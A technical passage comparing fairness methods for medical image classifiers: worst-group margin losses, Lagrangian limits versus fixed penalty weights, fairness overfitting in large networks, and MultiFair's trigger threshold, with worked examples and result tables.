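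Kurian and colleagues combine a ranking loss with the additive form. They keep cross-entropy and add two fairness terms, one for missed disease and one for false alarms. They also search for the worst subgroup across several sensitive attributes at once, so they choose it from a single pool that includes women, Black patients and patients over 60.

For every batch, the method averages the scores of the diseased images in each subgroup and selects the subgroup with the lowest average, the one most at risk of missed disease. Among healthy images it selects the subgroup with the highest average, the one most at risk of false alarms. Ideally, the lowest-scoring diseased image in the selected subgroup would still score above every healthy image in the batch. A condition on two extreme images makes a poor training signal, because only those two images would receive any gradient. Kurian and colleagues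 therefore replace the maximum of a set of numbers with the log-sum-exp, $\log\sum e^{x_i}$, which lies close to the maximum but also responds to values near it. With $\ell_i$ now standing for the logit of image $i$, the term for missed disease starts from

$$M^{+}=\log\sum_{\text{all healthy}}e^{\ell_i}+\log\sum_{\text{diseased, worst subgroup}}e^{-\ell_i}.$$

The first part approximates the highest logit among the healthy images. The second approximates the lowest logit among the worst subgroup's diseased images, with its sign reversed. $M^{+}$ is therefore positive when the two sets overlap. The term for false alarms, $M^{-}$, mirrors it and compares the worst subgroup's healthy images with all diseased images. A hinge, $\max(0,M)$, switches each term off once the separation is large enough, and the full loss is

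$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda^{+}\max(0,M^{+})+\lambda^{-}\max(0,M^{-}).$$

In the batch of eight, $M^{+}$ is 0.59 and $M^{-}$ is 0.09, so both terms are active. The next table shows how strongly each part of the loss pushes on the logits of the four diseased images when every penalty weight is 1. A positive number means the push raises the score.

| Push on the logit | A, 0.9 | A, 0.8 | B, 0.6 | B, 0.5 |
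|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.013 | +0.025 | +0.050 | +0.063 |
| Soft equalized-odds term | −0.011 | −0.020 | +0.030 | +0.031 |
| Worst-group margin, both terms | +0.055 | +0.123 | +0.729 | +1.093 |

The worst-group margin loss pushes up the scores of all diseased images, concentrating on the subgroup with the lowest scores. Lowering A's correct scores would increase this loss but reduce the soft equalized-odds term. At the same penalty weight, the margin loss pushes 35 times as hard as the soft term on B's image that scores 0.5.

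That strength depends on how many images of each kind happen to be in the batch. The log-sum-exp of $n$ equal numbers is the number itself plus $\log n$. If all 32 healthy images in a batch have one logit and all eight diseased images in the worst subgroup have another, then

$$M^{+}=\ell_{\text{healthy}}-\ell_{\text{diseased}}+\log 32+\log 8.$$

The two logarithms add up to 5.5, so the hinge is zero only when the diseased images are at least 5.5 logits above the healthy ones. If the scores are spread out, the average separation must be larger. For logits symmetric around zero, a separation of 5.5 means scores of 0.94 for the diseased images and 0.06 for the healthy ones. The required separation varies between batches.

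| Healthy images | Diseased images, worst subgroup | Separation required, logits | Equivalent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.85 and 0.15 |
| 32 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.94 and 0.06 |
| 32 | 16 | 6.2 | 0.96 and 0.04 |
| 64 | 16 | 6.9 | 0.97 and 0.03 |

A subgroup with one diseased image in the batch is thus held to a looser standard than a subgroup with sixteen, although a small and poorly served subgroup needs the opposite. Doubling the batch size tightens the standard for every subgroup. Dividing each sum by the number of images in it would remove the effect, but the published formula does not do this.

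Few diagnostic models separate the two classes that cleanly, so the hinge will seldom switch off. While it is on, the total push on the worst subgroup's diseased images equals $\lambda^{+}$, however many there are. With eight such images scoring 0.8 in a batch of 64, and a $\lambda^{+}$ of 0.5, that push is 20 times what cross-entropy exerts on them. The term acts more like an extra ranking loss on the weakest subgroup than a penalty on the gap, because it does not vanish at parity. Even if all subgroups had identical score distributions, one would still come out lowest in each batch, and the loss would keep pushing its diseased and healthy images apart.

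Kurian and colleagues tested it on two datasets, with six random seeds for each method and batches of 64. One consists of 3,300 retinal maps for glaucoma, with 1,100 patients from each of three racial groups. The other is a set of 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR on which the network has to recognise three findings at once. They compared the method with ordinary training and five rivals:

- FairBatch adjusts how many images each subgroup contributes to a batch.
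- GroupDRO gives more weight to the subgroup with the highest loss.
- JTT, short for "just train twice", gives more weight to images that an earlier model got wrong.
- Adversarial training makes it harder for a second network to guess the sensitive attribute.
- FaMI reduces the information about the sensitive attribute in the network's features.

The joint gap below is the ratio form of equalized odds, averaged over age, race and sex. Changes in AUC are relative to ordinary training, which reached an AUC of 0.845 on the retinal maps and 0.749 on the X-rays.

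| Method | Joint gap, retina | AUC change | Joint gap, chest | AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | | 0.254 | |
| FairBatch | 0.330 | −0.028 | 0.195 | −0.009 |
| GroupDRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| JTT | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| FaMI | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
| Worst-group margin | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

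On the retinal maps, the worst-group margin reduced the joint gap by more than a third and lowered AUC by 0.006. FaMI reduced the gap almost as much, and the difference between the two is within the standard errors of 0.033 and 0.044, but it lowered AUC ten times as much. Adversarial training lowered AUC only slightly more than the margin did, but it reduced the gap half as much. The margin's advantage is clearest for race, where its gap was 0.249 and the best competing method's was 0.304, with standard errors of 0.019 and 0.029. For age, FaMI did slightly better.

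The result may be weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The joint gap uses the ratio form, and the score that uses specificities instead improves only from 0.874 to 0.926 out of 1 on the retinal maps. Kurian and colleagues describe tuning their own penalty weights on validation data but describe no such tuning for the competing methods, which may have run at poor settings.

The small loss of AUC is consistent with how the term works, since it raises the scores of diseased images and lowers those of healthy ones, as cross-entropy does. The tests covered AUC and error rates but not calibration, which so strong a push on the scores could well disturb. The effects of the two terms also overlap. On the retinal maps, the term for missed disease alone brought the joint gap to 0.255 and the term for false alarms alone brought it to 0.248, so either one achieves more than three quarters of the reduction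 from using both.

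## Penalty weights compared with stated limits

Kurian and colleagues tuned two penalty weights and reduced the joint gap of their glaucoma classifier from 0.354 to 0.226. Their method has no setting for the largest acceptable gap, so 0.226 cannot be judged a pass or a fail. A hospital or regulator is more likely to specify a limit than a weight, for example that the TPR differ by no more than 0.05 between men and women. This limit is called the tolerance, written ε.

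### From a limit to a multiplier

Write θ for the network's parameters and $G(\theta)$ for the gap. Training under a limit means solving a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\theta)\le\varepsilon.$$

Ordinary gradient descent has no way to respect a side condition, so the Lagrangian method moves the condition into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(G(\theta)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

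For a fixed λ, minimising this expression is equivalent to minimising the penalised loss of the previous section, because the extra term λε is constant. In the Lagrangian method, λ is called the multiplier and changes during training. Training adjusts θ to lower the expression and λ to raise it. If the gap exceeds ε, the bracket is positive and increasing λ raises the expression without bound, so no model that breaks the limit can be a solution. If the gap is below ε, the bracket is negative, so the λ that maximises the expression is zero and only the task loss remains.

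In practice the software alternates between the two. On each batch it measures the gap $G_t$ and updates the multiplier,

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,(G_t-\varepsilon)\big),$$

and then takes a normal gradient step on the parameters with $\lambda_{t+1}$ as the penalty weight. The number η is the dual step size, which sets how fast the multiplier reacts. Take the batch of eight images from the previous section, where the soft TPR gap was 0.30, and let ε be 0.05 and η be 1. If the gap shrinks over five steps as in the second column, the multiplier moves as in the last.

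| Step | Soft TPR gap | Gap minus ε | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

The multiplier is a running total of the amounts by which the gap has exceeded the limit, minus the amounts by which it has fallen below it, and it never goes below zero. It stops changing only when the gap equals ε, or when the multiplier is zero and the gap stays below ε. Real training runs use a much smaller η and take thousands of steps.

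A limit does not specify how the gap should close. With a penalty on the difference between the subgroups' mean scores, training in this batch starts to lower the score $p$ of a diseased image from subgroup A once λ exceeds $1/(4p)$. After step 2 the multiplier is 0.40, which is high enough to lower any of A's diseased-image scores above 0.63. The model can then meet the limit partly by levelling down.

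Under standard conditions, the final value of the multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable task loss would fall if the limit were loosened slightly. A value of zero means the limit does not raise that loss. A multiplier that keeps growing often means that the model cannot meet the limit.

### Solutions that no weight can reach

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the main case for limits in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. They argue that a fixed weight is the wrong default whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, partly for a mathematical reason. If the task loss and the gap are both convex functions of the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier leads to the same solution as the limit. For neural networks these functions are not convex, and there may be no weight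 that gives the same solution.

Their example has one variable, $x$, between 0 and π/2. The task loss is $\cos x$, the gap is $\sin x$, and the limit is $\sin x\le 0.6$. As $x$ grows, the task loss falls and the gap rises, so the best permitted $x$ is the one where the gap reaches 0.6. This is about 0.64, which gives a task loss of 0.8.

With a fixed weight $c$, the loss is $\cos x+c\sin x$, which equals 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$. The curve bends downwards everywhere between these ends, so its minimum is always at one of them. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, where the gap is 1, as it would be without a penalty. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x=0$, where the gap is zero and the task loss is as high as it can be. At $c=1$ the two ends tie. No weight puts the minimum at the constrained solution, $x=0.64$. The multiplier there is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and setting $c$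 to that value makes $x=0.64$ the highest point of the curve, with a loss of 1.25.

The same thing happens with any model whose trade-off curve, the set of best available combinations of task loss and gap, is concave near the limit. Whether the curves of medical classifiers are concave there is an empirical question. Ramirez and colleagues admit that checking would require knowing the curve around the limit, and that anyone who knows it has already solved the constrained problem.

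This example is also difficult for the Lagrangian method. For any fixed multiplier, the loss has the same arch shape, so the plain update either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at an endpoint. Ramirez and colleagues found the correct solution at every limit they tried, but only with a damped update.

A fixed weight would also have worked if it had applied only to the part of the gap above the limit. The loss $\cos x+c\max(0,\sin x-0.6)$ has its lowest point at $x=0.64$ for every $c$ above 2, because it equals 0.8 there and $0.4c$ at $x=\pi/2$. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the violation from their criticism. The example therefore supports writing the limit ε into the loss. A multiplier is one way to do this, and some fairness terms do it with a trigger threshold.

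### What it costs to find a weight

Penalty weights are hard to choose because a given value has no fixed meaning. The same λ was ten times as strong in one soft version of equalized odds as in another, and its effect also changed with the share of diseased images in the batch. Developers therefore have to guess a value, train the model, measure the gap and guess again. Requirements on several attributes make this much harder because the weights interact. With TPR and FPR limits for sex, age and race, there are six weights, and trying every combination of five values for each would take 15,625 training runs. By contrast, a stated limit has a fixed meaning. A tolerance of 0.05 on the TPR gap allows a difference of up to five missed cases per 100 diseased patients between groups, on any dataset and in any network.

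Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the search for a penalty weight on a network that reads handwritten digits and must leave at least half of its parameters unused. Starting from one weight that was too low and one that was too high, they needed five more runs, for seven in all, to get within a percentage point of the target. They describe overshooting the target as harmful, but all seven networks had a training accuracy of at least 99.96%, including the one that kept only a quarter of its parameters, so the drawback in this example was the computing time.

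Ramirez and colleagues' other experiment compares the two approaches directly, on a task that is not medical. They trained a linear classifier on 400 artificial points in two dimensions, half in class 0 and half in class 1. The average predicted probability of class 0 had to be at least 70%, which forces the model to get some points wrong. They took 20 numbers, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, and used them both as fixed penalty weights and as dual step sizes for the Lagrangian method.

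| | Fixed penalty weight | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that landed on the 70% target | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Average probability, best run | 75% | 70% |
| Accuracy of that run | 74% | 84% |

The 14 smallest weights left the average probability between 50% and 54%, so the requirement had almost no effect on the model. The six largest raised it to 75% or more. Only the five smallest step sizes failed, because the multiplier grew too slowly to reach its final value within 10,000 steps.

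The ten-point difference in accuracy is mostly an effect of the grid. In the successful Lagrangian runs the multiplier settled at 1.83, but the grid of weights jumps from 1 to 2.15. The weight of 2.15 overshot the target by five points and lost accuracy as a result. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search may well find a weight that gives 70%. The sound part of the result is that a wide range of step sizes led to the same model, while each weight led to a different one. In their timings, using a multiplier also made runs only slightly longer, by about 5% here and under 2% for the digit network.

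Results are less clear in a test with real people and real subgroups. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, used US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. On the 17,917 records from Oklahoma, they limited the difference in loss between White and non-White people. They compared four constrained algorithms with ordinary training and with a fixed penalty on the accuracy gap. The table shows results on the test records, averaged over ten runs. The equalized-odds distance is the average distance of the subgroups' TPRs and FPRs from their mean, so smaller is fairer.

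| Method | Equalized-odds distance | Share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Limit: switching subgradient | 0.168 | 21.2% |
| Limit: stochastic ghost | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Limit: augmented Lagrangian | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Limit: smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.108 | 22.3% |

The smoothed augmented Lagrangian, a refinement of the multiplier method, reduced the distance by almost a third and added 1.4 points of error. The penalty reduced it by a tenth and added almost no error. One of the constrained algorithms was no fairer than ordinary training, because meeting the limit on the loss did not produce a matching change in the error rates. The constrained methods differ more from one another than the best of them differs from the penalty.

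In a second task, with records from Virginia and marital status as the sensitive attribute, a well-chosen weight performed about as well as the constrained algorithms. Kliachkin and colleagues report that finding the weight took considerable preliminary computation and that results were sensitive to it. The constrained algorithms, especially the smoothed Lagrangian, were less sensitive to their own settings, but the researchers still tuned those settings, three to six for each algorithm, by grid search. A single run of a constrained algorithm is therefore enough only after someone has found step sizes that work for that kind of problem.

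### How a requirement can slip

The last argument Ramirez and colleagues make is about accountability. A team that must keep a fairness gap at zero might train with a penalty, find accuracy too low, and lower the weight from 1 to 0.5. The gap grows, but the change looks like routine tuning, and if the team reports only accuracy, nobody outside learns that it has relaxed the requirement. Raising the limit ε from 0 to 0.03 has the same effect on the model, but the team has to write down the new requirement, and anyone can check the model against it.

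Ramirez and colleagues offer no experiment to support this claim, which is about reporting. If a team trains with a fixed weight, publishes a tolerance in advance and tests the finished model against it on patients the model has not seen, that team is as accountable as one that used a multiplier.

Writing ε into the training loss can mislead, because training applies the limit to a surrogate instead of the real gap. In the batch of eight, a soft TPR gap of 0.30 went with a real gap of 0, 0.50 or 1, depending on the decision threshold. A model that meets a tolerance of 0.05 on average scores may therefore still miss disease more often in one group than in another. A very small ε is also meaningless if chance alone produces larger gaps. On the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, where chance gives a median race gap of 0.046 in AUC, a perfectly fair model would often fail a limit of 0.03.

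### Soft preferences, oscillation and noise

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is the better choice when a gap should be discouraged but need not stay under a fixed value. Many gaps in medical imaging are of this kind. For example, there is no agreed figure for an acceptable difference in AUC between age groups, so a limit would impose a sharp cutoff that clinical opinion doesn't support. They also accept that penalties are simple and often good enough. They argue only that convenience doesn't justify treating a firm requirement as something to trade against accuracy.

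Another difficulty is that the gap can oscillate around the limit. The multiplier sums past violations, so it is highest when the gap first falls to the limit. The penalty then keeps reducing the gap until it is well below ε. In the five-step example, with the gap steady at 0.02, the multiplier would need another 14 steps to fall from 0.42 to zero. By then the task loss may have widened the gap again, and the cycle repeats.

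The augmented Lagrangian method adds a term that responds to the current violation as well as to the past ones. In the form that Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, use, the weight that acts on the gap at any moment is

$$\max\big(0,\;\lambda+2\alpha\,(G-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where α is a positive constant that training raises from time to time. At step 5 of the example, with α at 5, this weight is 0.42 − 0.30, or 0.12, so the pressure eases as soon as there is slack. The damped update that Ramirez and colleagues needed for the cosine example is equivalent.

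Boero and colleagues tried both versions on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records often used in fairness studies. The models predicted reoffending, with a limit on how much a prediction could change when only a protected attribute such as gender changed. The plain multipliers oscillated throughout training, while the augmented ones settled. The share of predictions that flipped when the recorded gender changed fell from 7.6% to 1.5%, and accuracy improved slightly. Saving many models during the plain run and picking one at random for each prediction worked about as well, but a hospital would have to store and deploy all of them.

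Noise in the batches is harder to deal with, because it accumulates in the multiplier. A batch of 64 glaucoma scans may contain three diseased scans from Asian patients and about 25 from everyone else. If the diseased scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 in both groups and the true means are equal, the absolute difference between the two batch means is still about 0.12 on average. With ε at 0.05, the multiplier would keep rising by about 0.07η per step on average, even though the model has no gap. The same noise affects training with a fixed weight, but the weight does not grow.

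Setting one limit of ε on subgroup A's mean minus B's and another on B's minus A's avoids the problem, because positive and negative errors then cancel over many batches. Kliachkin and colleagues use these signed limits and also reduce the noise by drawing equal numbers of records from each subgroup.

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) instead uses a final layer that adjusts each batch of predictions until they meet the limit. The guarantee depends on the batch size, both in training and in use. For small batches, the method therefore carries a multiplier over from one batch to the next, so that single batches may exceed the limit as long as the total does not. In a clinic, this would make one patient's result depend on which other patients arrived around the same time, which is difficult to justify to the patient.

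*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) extends the theory from limits that allow a gap of at most ε to exact equalities, such as a fixed rate of positive predictions for each subgroup. Multiplier methods still work with equalities, but they need stronger assumptions, including a model flexible enough to satisfy the equality.

### When the training gap disappears

Weights and limits both act on the gap in the training images, a weakness that none of these refinements removes. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly. A classifier that gets every training image right has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every subgroup, so its gap is zero and it meets any tolerance.

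Soft fairness penalties also weaken as the network fits its training data. If every diseased training image scores above 0.99, the soft TPR gap cannot exceed 0.01. A constraint with a tolerance of 0.05 is then satisfied, and its multiplier falls to zero. A penalty with a fixed weight stays in the loss, but its gradient with respect to each logit is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which at a score of 0.99 is about a twenty-fifth of its value at 0.5. The network may still miss more disease in one subgroup of new patients, and the training loss does not reflect this. A demographic parity penalty stays active when prevalence differs between subgroups, because even a perfect classifier violates parity, but it then pushes scores away from the correct labels.

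In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise five findings in CheXpert chest X-rays, adding one of three fixed penalties intended to equalise performance between men and women. The equal-loss penalty targets the difference in task loss, the equalized-odds penalty uses soft error rates, and the disparate-impact penalty uses the ratio of average scores. The table gives the AUC gap between the sexes, averaged over the five findings.

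| | Training images | Validation images (about 44,700) | Test images (234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate-impact penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The penalties probably did very little. The training gap was close to zero before any penalty, so there was almost nothing to reduce, and on the validation set, which is much larger than the test set, the gap was tiny with every method. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair, and the results in the test column seem to support this. But the test set has only 234 X-rays, and with about a hundred images per sex, an AUC can easily change by several hundredths by chance.

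Cherepanova and colleagues also tried computing the penalty on held-out images, which the network does not fit perfectly at the start. The test gap was still 0.054 to 0.091, and the gap on the held-out images was slightly larger than under ordinary training. They think the network overfitted the penalty on these images too, which had in effect become training data because they supplied a gradient.

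Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, isolated the role of network size by training the same type of network at many widths, some below and some above the width of about 11 needed to fit the training set. They used MinDiff, the main fairness penalty in Google's TensorFlow software, which compares the distributions of scores that positive images receive in two subgroups. The task was to recognise blond hair in 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the subgroups. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and networks missed blond men far more often than blond women. In the table, the small network has a width of 5 and the large one a width of 64. All figures are percentages or percentage points on test images.

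| | No penalty | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network: gap in miss rate | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| Small network: error | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Large network: gap in miss rate | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Large network: error | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The penalty cut the gap by almost 12 points in the small network. In the large one it changed the gap by less than the variation between runs and still raised the error. The training curves show that the penalty stopped acting on the large network after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, when the task loss on the training images reached zero and the training gap went to zero with it. The small network's task loss never reached zero, so its penalty stayed active to the end.

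Medical networks behave similarly when the dataset is small. In *FairTune*, a large pretrained network reached a near-perfect AUC in every subgroup of the training images from Papila, a collection of eye photographs for glaucoma, and a clear gap between subgroups appeared only on the validation images. *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification* (Mouheb, Elbatel, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tracked training on eye photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays with deliberately biased labels. The network's internal features differed between subgroups at first, then converged as it memorised every image. A fairness term therefore has less difference between subgroups to reduce as training continues. With biased labels, the disappearance of the gap also means that the network has learned the wrong labels as thoroughly as the right ones.

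Later work treats this as a separate form of overfitting. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with three fairness penalties on COMPAS. For all four methods, the demographic parity gap was larger on new data than in training, especially with few training records. With some penalties, this increase was twice as large as with ordinary training.

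They also derived an upper bound on the difference. It grows with how much the trained model depends on its particular training data, and with the quantity

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two subgroups. For 1,000 patients split evenly this is 0.0040. For a split of 900 to 100 it is 0.0109, almost three times as much, so the smaller subgroup largely determines how far a training gap can be trusted. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a matching condition: a gap measured in training carries over only if the model has not adapted too closely to the sample and no subgroup is vanishingly small.

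Limits also come with guarantees, but these have the same weakness. Boero and colleagues prove that a model trained with their method exceeds the limit on new data by at most a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. The proof assumes that training and true averages lie within that margin of each other for every model the network could become. For a network large enough to memorise its training set, the margin is too wide to be useful. Kliachkin and colleagues found that a model trained with the fixed penalty on the Virginia data met the limit for all five marital groups in training but eventually exceeded it for divorced people on the test records. They add that no existing algorithm has convergence guarantees for fairness limits on standard neural networks.

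The recent tests of constrained training described here used census, criminal-justice and artificial data, but an older one used medical images. Lokhande, Akash and colleagues (2020), in *FairALM*, trained a tuberculosis classifier with an augmented Lagrangian on 662 chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and 138 from Montgomery County in the United States. The sensitive attribute was the hospital, because the two used different machines that left distinct marks on the images. Although training accuracy reached 100% very early, the test error and the gap between hospitals were lower with the limit than without it, and varied less between runs. These results are encouraging, but only a quarter of the images were used for testing, including about 35 from Montgomery County. Lokhande and colleagues also report the smallest gap among all settings that came within 90% of the best accuracy, which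 favours runs where the gap was small by chance.

The most direct remedy is to stop the network from fitting its training images completely. Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with four ways of doing this: smaller batches, early stopping, weight decay and flooding. Early stopping ends training once the task loss on validation images has risen for a while. Weight decay penalises large parameters. Flooding replaces the task loss with $|L_{\text{task}}-b|+b$, so when the loss falls below a chosen level $b$, training pushes it back up and the fairness term can still have an effect. Smaller batches helped only networks just about large enough to fit the training set, while the other three methods also helped larger networks.

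To compare the results, they adjusted each model's decision thresholds until the gap in miss rate was at most 10 points and then measured the error. For the largest network on the celebrity photographs, the error was 5.8% without MinDiff, 6.1% with MinDiff at λ = 1.5, and 4.7% when they added either early stopping or flooding. With early stopping, the error also fell as λ rose, from 5.5% at 0.5 to 4.7% at 1.5, which suggests that the penalty was working again. On a second dataset, of birds against land and water backgrounds, flooding helped little, and early stopping and weight decay did better, so no remedy was best everywhere. Too much weight decay raised the largest network's error to 6.6%, which was worse than with no remedy.

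## Thresholds on the gap and thresholds on the diagnosis

A fairness term can stop working when a network memorises its training images. Some methods also switch the term off deliberately, measuring the gap during training and using the term only while the gap exceeds a trigger threshold, τ. The trigger threshold differs from the tolerance ε, which limits the gap of the finished model, and from the decision threshold, the score above which the model classifies an image as diseased. Papers do not always keep these names distinct. Zubair and colleagues call the trigger in their glaucoma classifier, MultiFair, the "fairness threshold", which sounds like a limit on the finished model's gap.

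### How MultiFair's trigger works

MultiFair takes two kinds of eye image for each patient, a flat image of the retina and a three-dimensional scan of its layers. Each kind has its own encoder, and further network layers combine the two into one prediction. Part of the training procedure stops one kind from dominating the other. The rest deals with subgroups, starting with an estimate of each subgroup's AUC.

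The true AUC has the same defect as the TPR. It changes only when a diseased image overtakes a healthy one, so it has no useful gradient. Zubair and colleagues replace it with a surrogate that compares every diseased image $p$ with every healthy image $n$ from the same subgroup in the batch:

$$\tilde A_g = 1-\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{p}\sum_{n}\log\big(1+e^{-(z_p-z_n)}\big).$$

Here $z$ is the network's output, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of diseased and healthy images. A pair of one diseased and one healthy image adds little to the sum if the diseased image scores far higher, and a lot if it scores lower.

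The surrogate has a different scale from the AUC. If every image has the same score, the true AUC is 0.5, but each pair contributes log 2, so the surrogate is 1 − log 2, or about 0.31. The surrogate also depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas the AUC depends only on their order. In the earlier batch of eight images, every diseased image scores higher than every healthy one in both subgroups, so both true AUCs are 1. The surrogate, computed on logits, is 0.95 for subgroup A and 0.80 for subgroup B. Computed on scores between 0 and 1, it is 0.58 and 0.47, and it cannot exceed 0.69 even for a perfect classifier.

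A batch may contain no diseased images, or no healthy ones, from a small subgroup. The algorithm then has no pairs to compare and sets the surrogate to 0.5.

Single batches give very noisy estimates, so MultiFair keeps a running value $A_g$ for each subgroup and encoder:

$$A_g \leftarrow s\,A_g+(1-s)\,\tilde A_g.$$

A smoothing factor $s$ of 0.9 worked best in Zubair and colleagues' tests. At that setting, each new batch contributes a tenth of the running value, and its influence halves after about seven batches. If the batches are independent, the smoothing cuts random variation to about 23% of that in a single batch.

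The fairness loss is the average distance of the subgroups' running values from their mean $A$, averaged over the two encoders. For two subgroups it equals half the gap, so running values of 0.80 and 0.76 give a loss of 0.02. The loss falls equally whether the lower value rises or the higher one drops, so training can reduce it by levelling down. The loss also affects the network less than its weight suggests, because only the current batch supplies a gradient, and that batch makes up a tenth of the running value. A weight of 0.5 on this loss therefore acts like a weight of 0.05 on the same loss computed from one batch.

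MultiFair also changes the size of the training step. Each subgroup gets a factor

$$F_g = 1+\delta\,\frac{A-A_g}{\tau},$$

where δ is a strength setting. With τ at 0.04 and δ at 0.4, a subgroup 0.02 below the average gets a factor of 1.2, and one 0.02 above it gets 0.8. The two settings enter the formula only through the ratio δ/τ, which is 10 here. Halving τ thus doubles the strength of the correction as well as making the trigger more sensitive. The recommended range for τ runs from 0 to 0.08, although at 0 the formula would divide by zero.

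The factors do not act on the subgroups' own images. The software averages them into a single number for the batch, weighted by each subgroup's share $p_g$ of the images, and multiplies the encoder's whole gradient by it:

$$f=\sum_g p_g F_g = 1+\frac{\delta}{\tau}\Big(A-\sum_g p_g A_g\Big).$$

If every subgroup has the same share, the weighted average equals the plain average and $f$ is exactly 1, no matter how large the gap is. With unequal shares the effect is still small. For race on FairVision, Zubair and colleagues set τ to 0.02 and δ to 0.6, so δ/τ is 30. The table uses the test AUCs in place of the running values.

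| Subgroup | Share of patients | AUC | Group factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 8.5% | 0.890 | 0.10 |
| Black | 14.9% | 0.832 | 1.87 |
| White | 76.6% | 0.860 | 1.03 |
| Whole batch | 100% | | 1.07 |

The factor for Black patients is 18 times that for Asian patients, but the encoder's step is only 7% larger than normal, and the increase applies equally to all images. The factor favours Black patients only by giving slightly more weight to batches that happen to include many of them. In a batch of 64 with 5 Asian patients, the factor for the whole batch is 1.01 if 4 of the others are Black and 1.15 if 15 are. An optimiser such as Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, would cancel most of the steady part of the increase.

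For each batch, MultiFair's activation rule takes the AUC of the combined prediction in every subgroup and subtracts the lowest from the highest. If the difference is at least τ, training uses the fairness loss and the batch factor. Otherwise it uses neither. Zubair and colleagues call the rule heuristic and say they use it to avoid needless computation and updates.

The trigger depends on the combined prediction, while the correction depends on each encoder separately. If both encoders rank the subgroups equally well but the combined prediction does not, the trigger fires even though the fairness loss is zero.

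### How often noise sets off the trigger

Zubair and colleagues define the surrogate in detail but do not specify whether the trigger compares surrogates or true AUCs, or whether it uses running values. In the batch of eight, the gap in true AUC is zero, so a trigger based on true AUCs would stay off. The surrogate gap is 0.15 on logits and 0.11 on scores, so a trigger based on the surrogate would fire at any τ in the recommended range.

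Chance alone can also push the measured gap above a small τ. A batch of 64 FairVision patients holds about 27 men and 37 women. If both sexes have a true AUC of 0.86, the usual formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives a standard deviation of about 0.10 for the difference between their AUCs in a batch. A trigger at 0.04 would then fire in roughly two thirds of batches, even though there is no real gap. With running values, it would fire in about 8%.

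Smoothing helps much less for race. The same batch holds about five Asian patients, and even the running value of their AUC varies by about 0.04, twice the τ of 0.02. When a batch has no usable pairs, the fallback value also lowers a running value of 0.80 to 0.77, as if the model had become worse for that subgroup. At the start of training, when the surrogate is near 0.31, the same fallback value makes the model look better for that subgroup than for the rest.

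Results on CheXpert are consistent with this. Zubair and colleagues trained MultiFair to recognise 13 chest findings, with sex as the sensitive attribute and batches of 128. The fairness term was active in 17% of batches for edema, which has 44,830 training images, and in 72% for a rare group of lung-lining abnormalities, which has 5,536. For that rare group, 26% of batches also needed the fallback value. On the test images, average sensitivity over all findings at 90% specificity was 46.9% for men and 46.6% for women, and the difference was only about one point for a model that used a single X-ray view and no fairness method. A gap this small would seldom activate the fairness term without noise, though averaging over 13 findings may hide differences that cancel out.

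On FairVision, the number of batches in which the trigger fired fell steadily with each epoch. Zubair and colleagues take this as evidence that the rule converges without switching on and off indefinitely, but a network that is fitting its training images would produce the same curve. They also found that validation performance started to worsen after five or six epochs while the subgroup gaps kept shrinking, so they stopped training early.

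### The gap that remains on new patients

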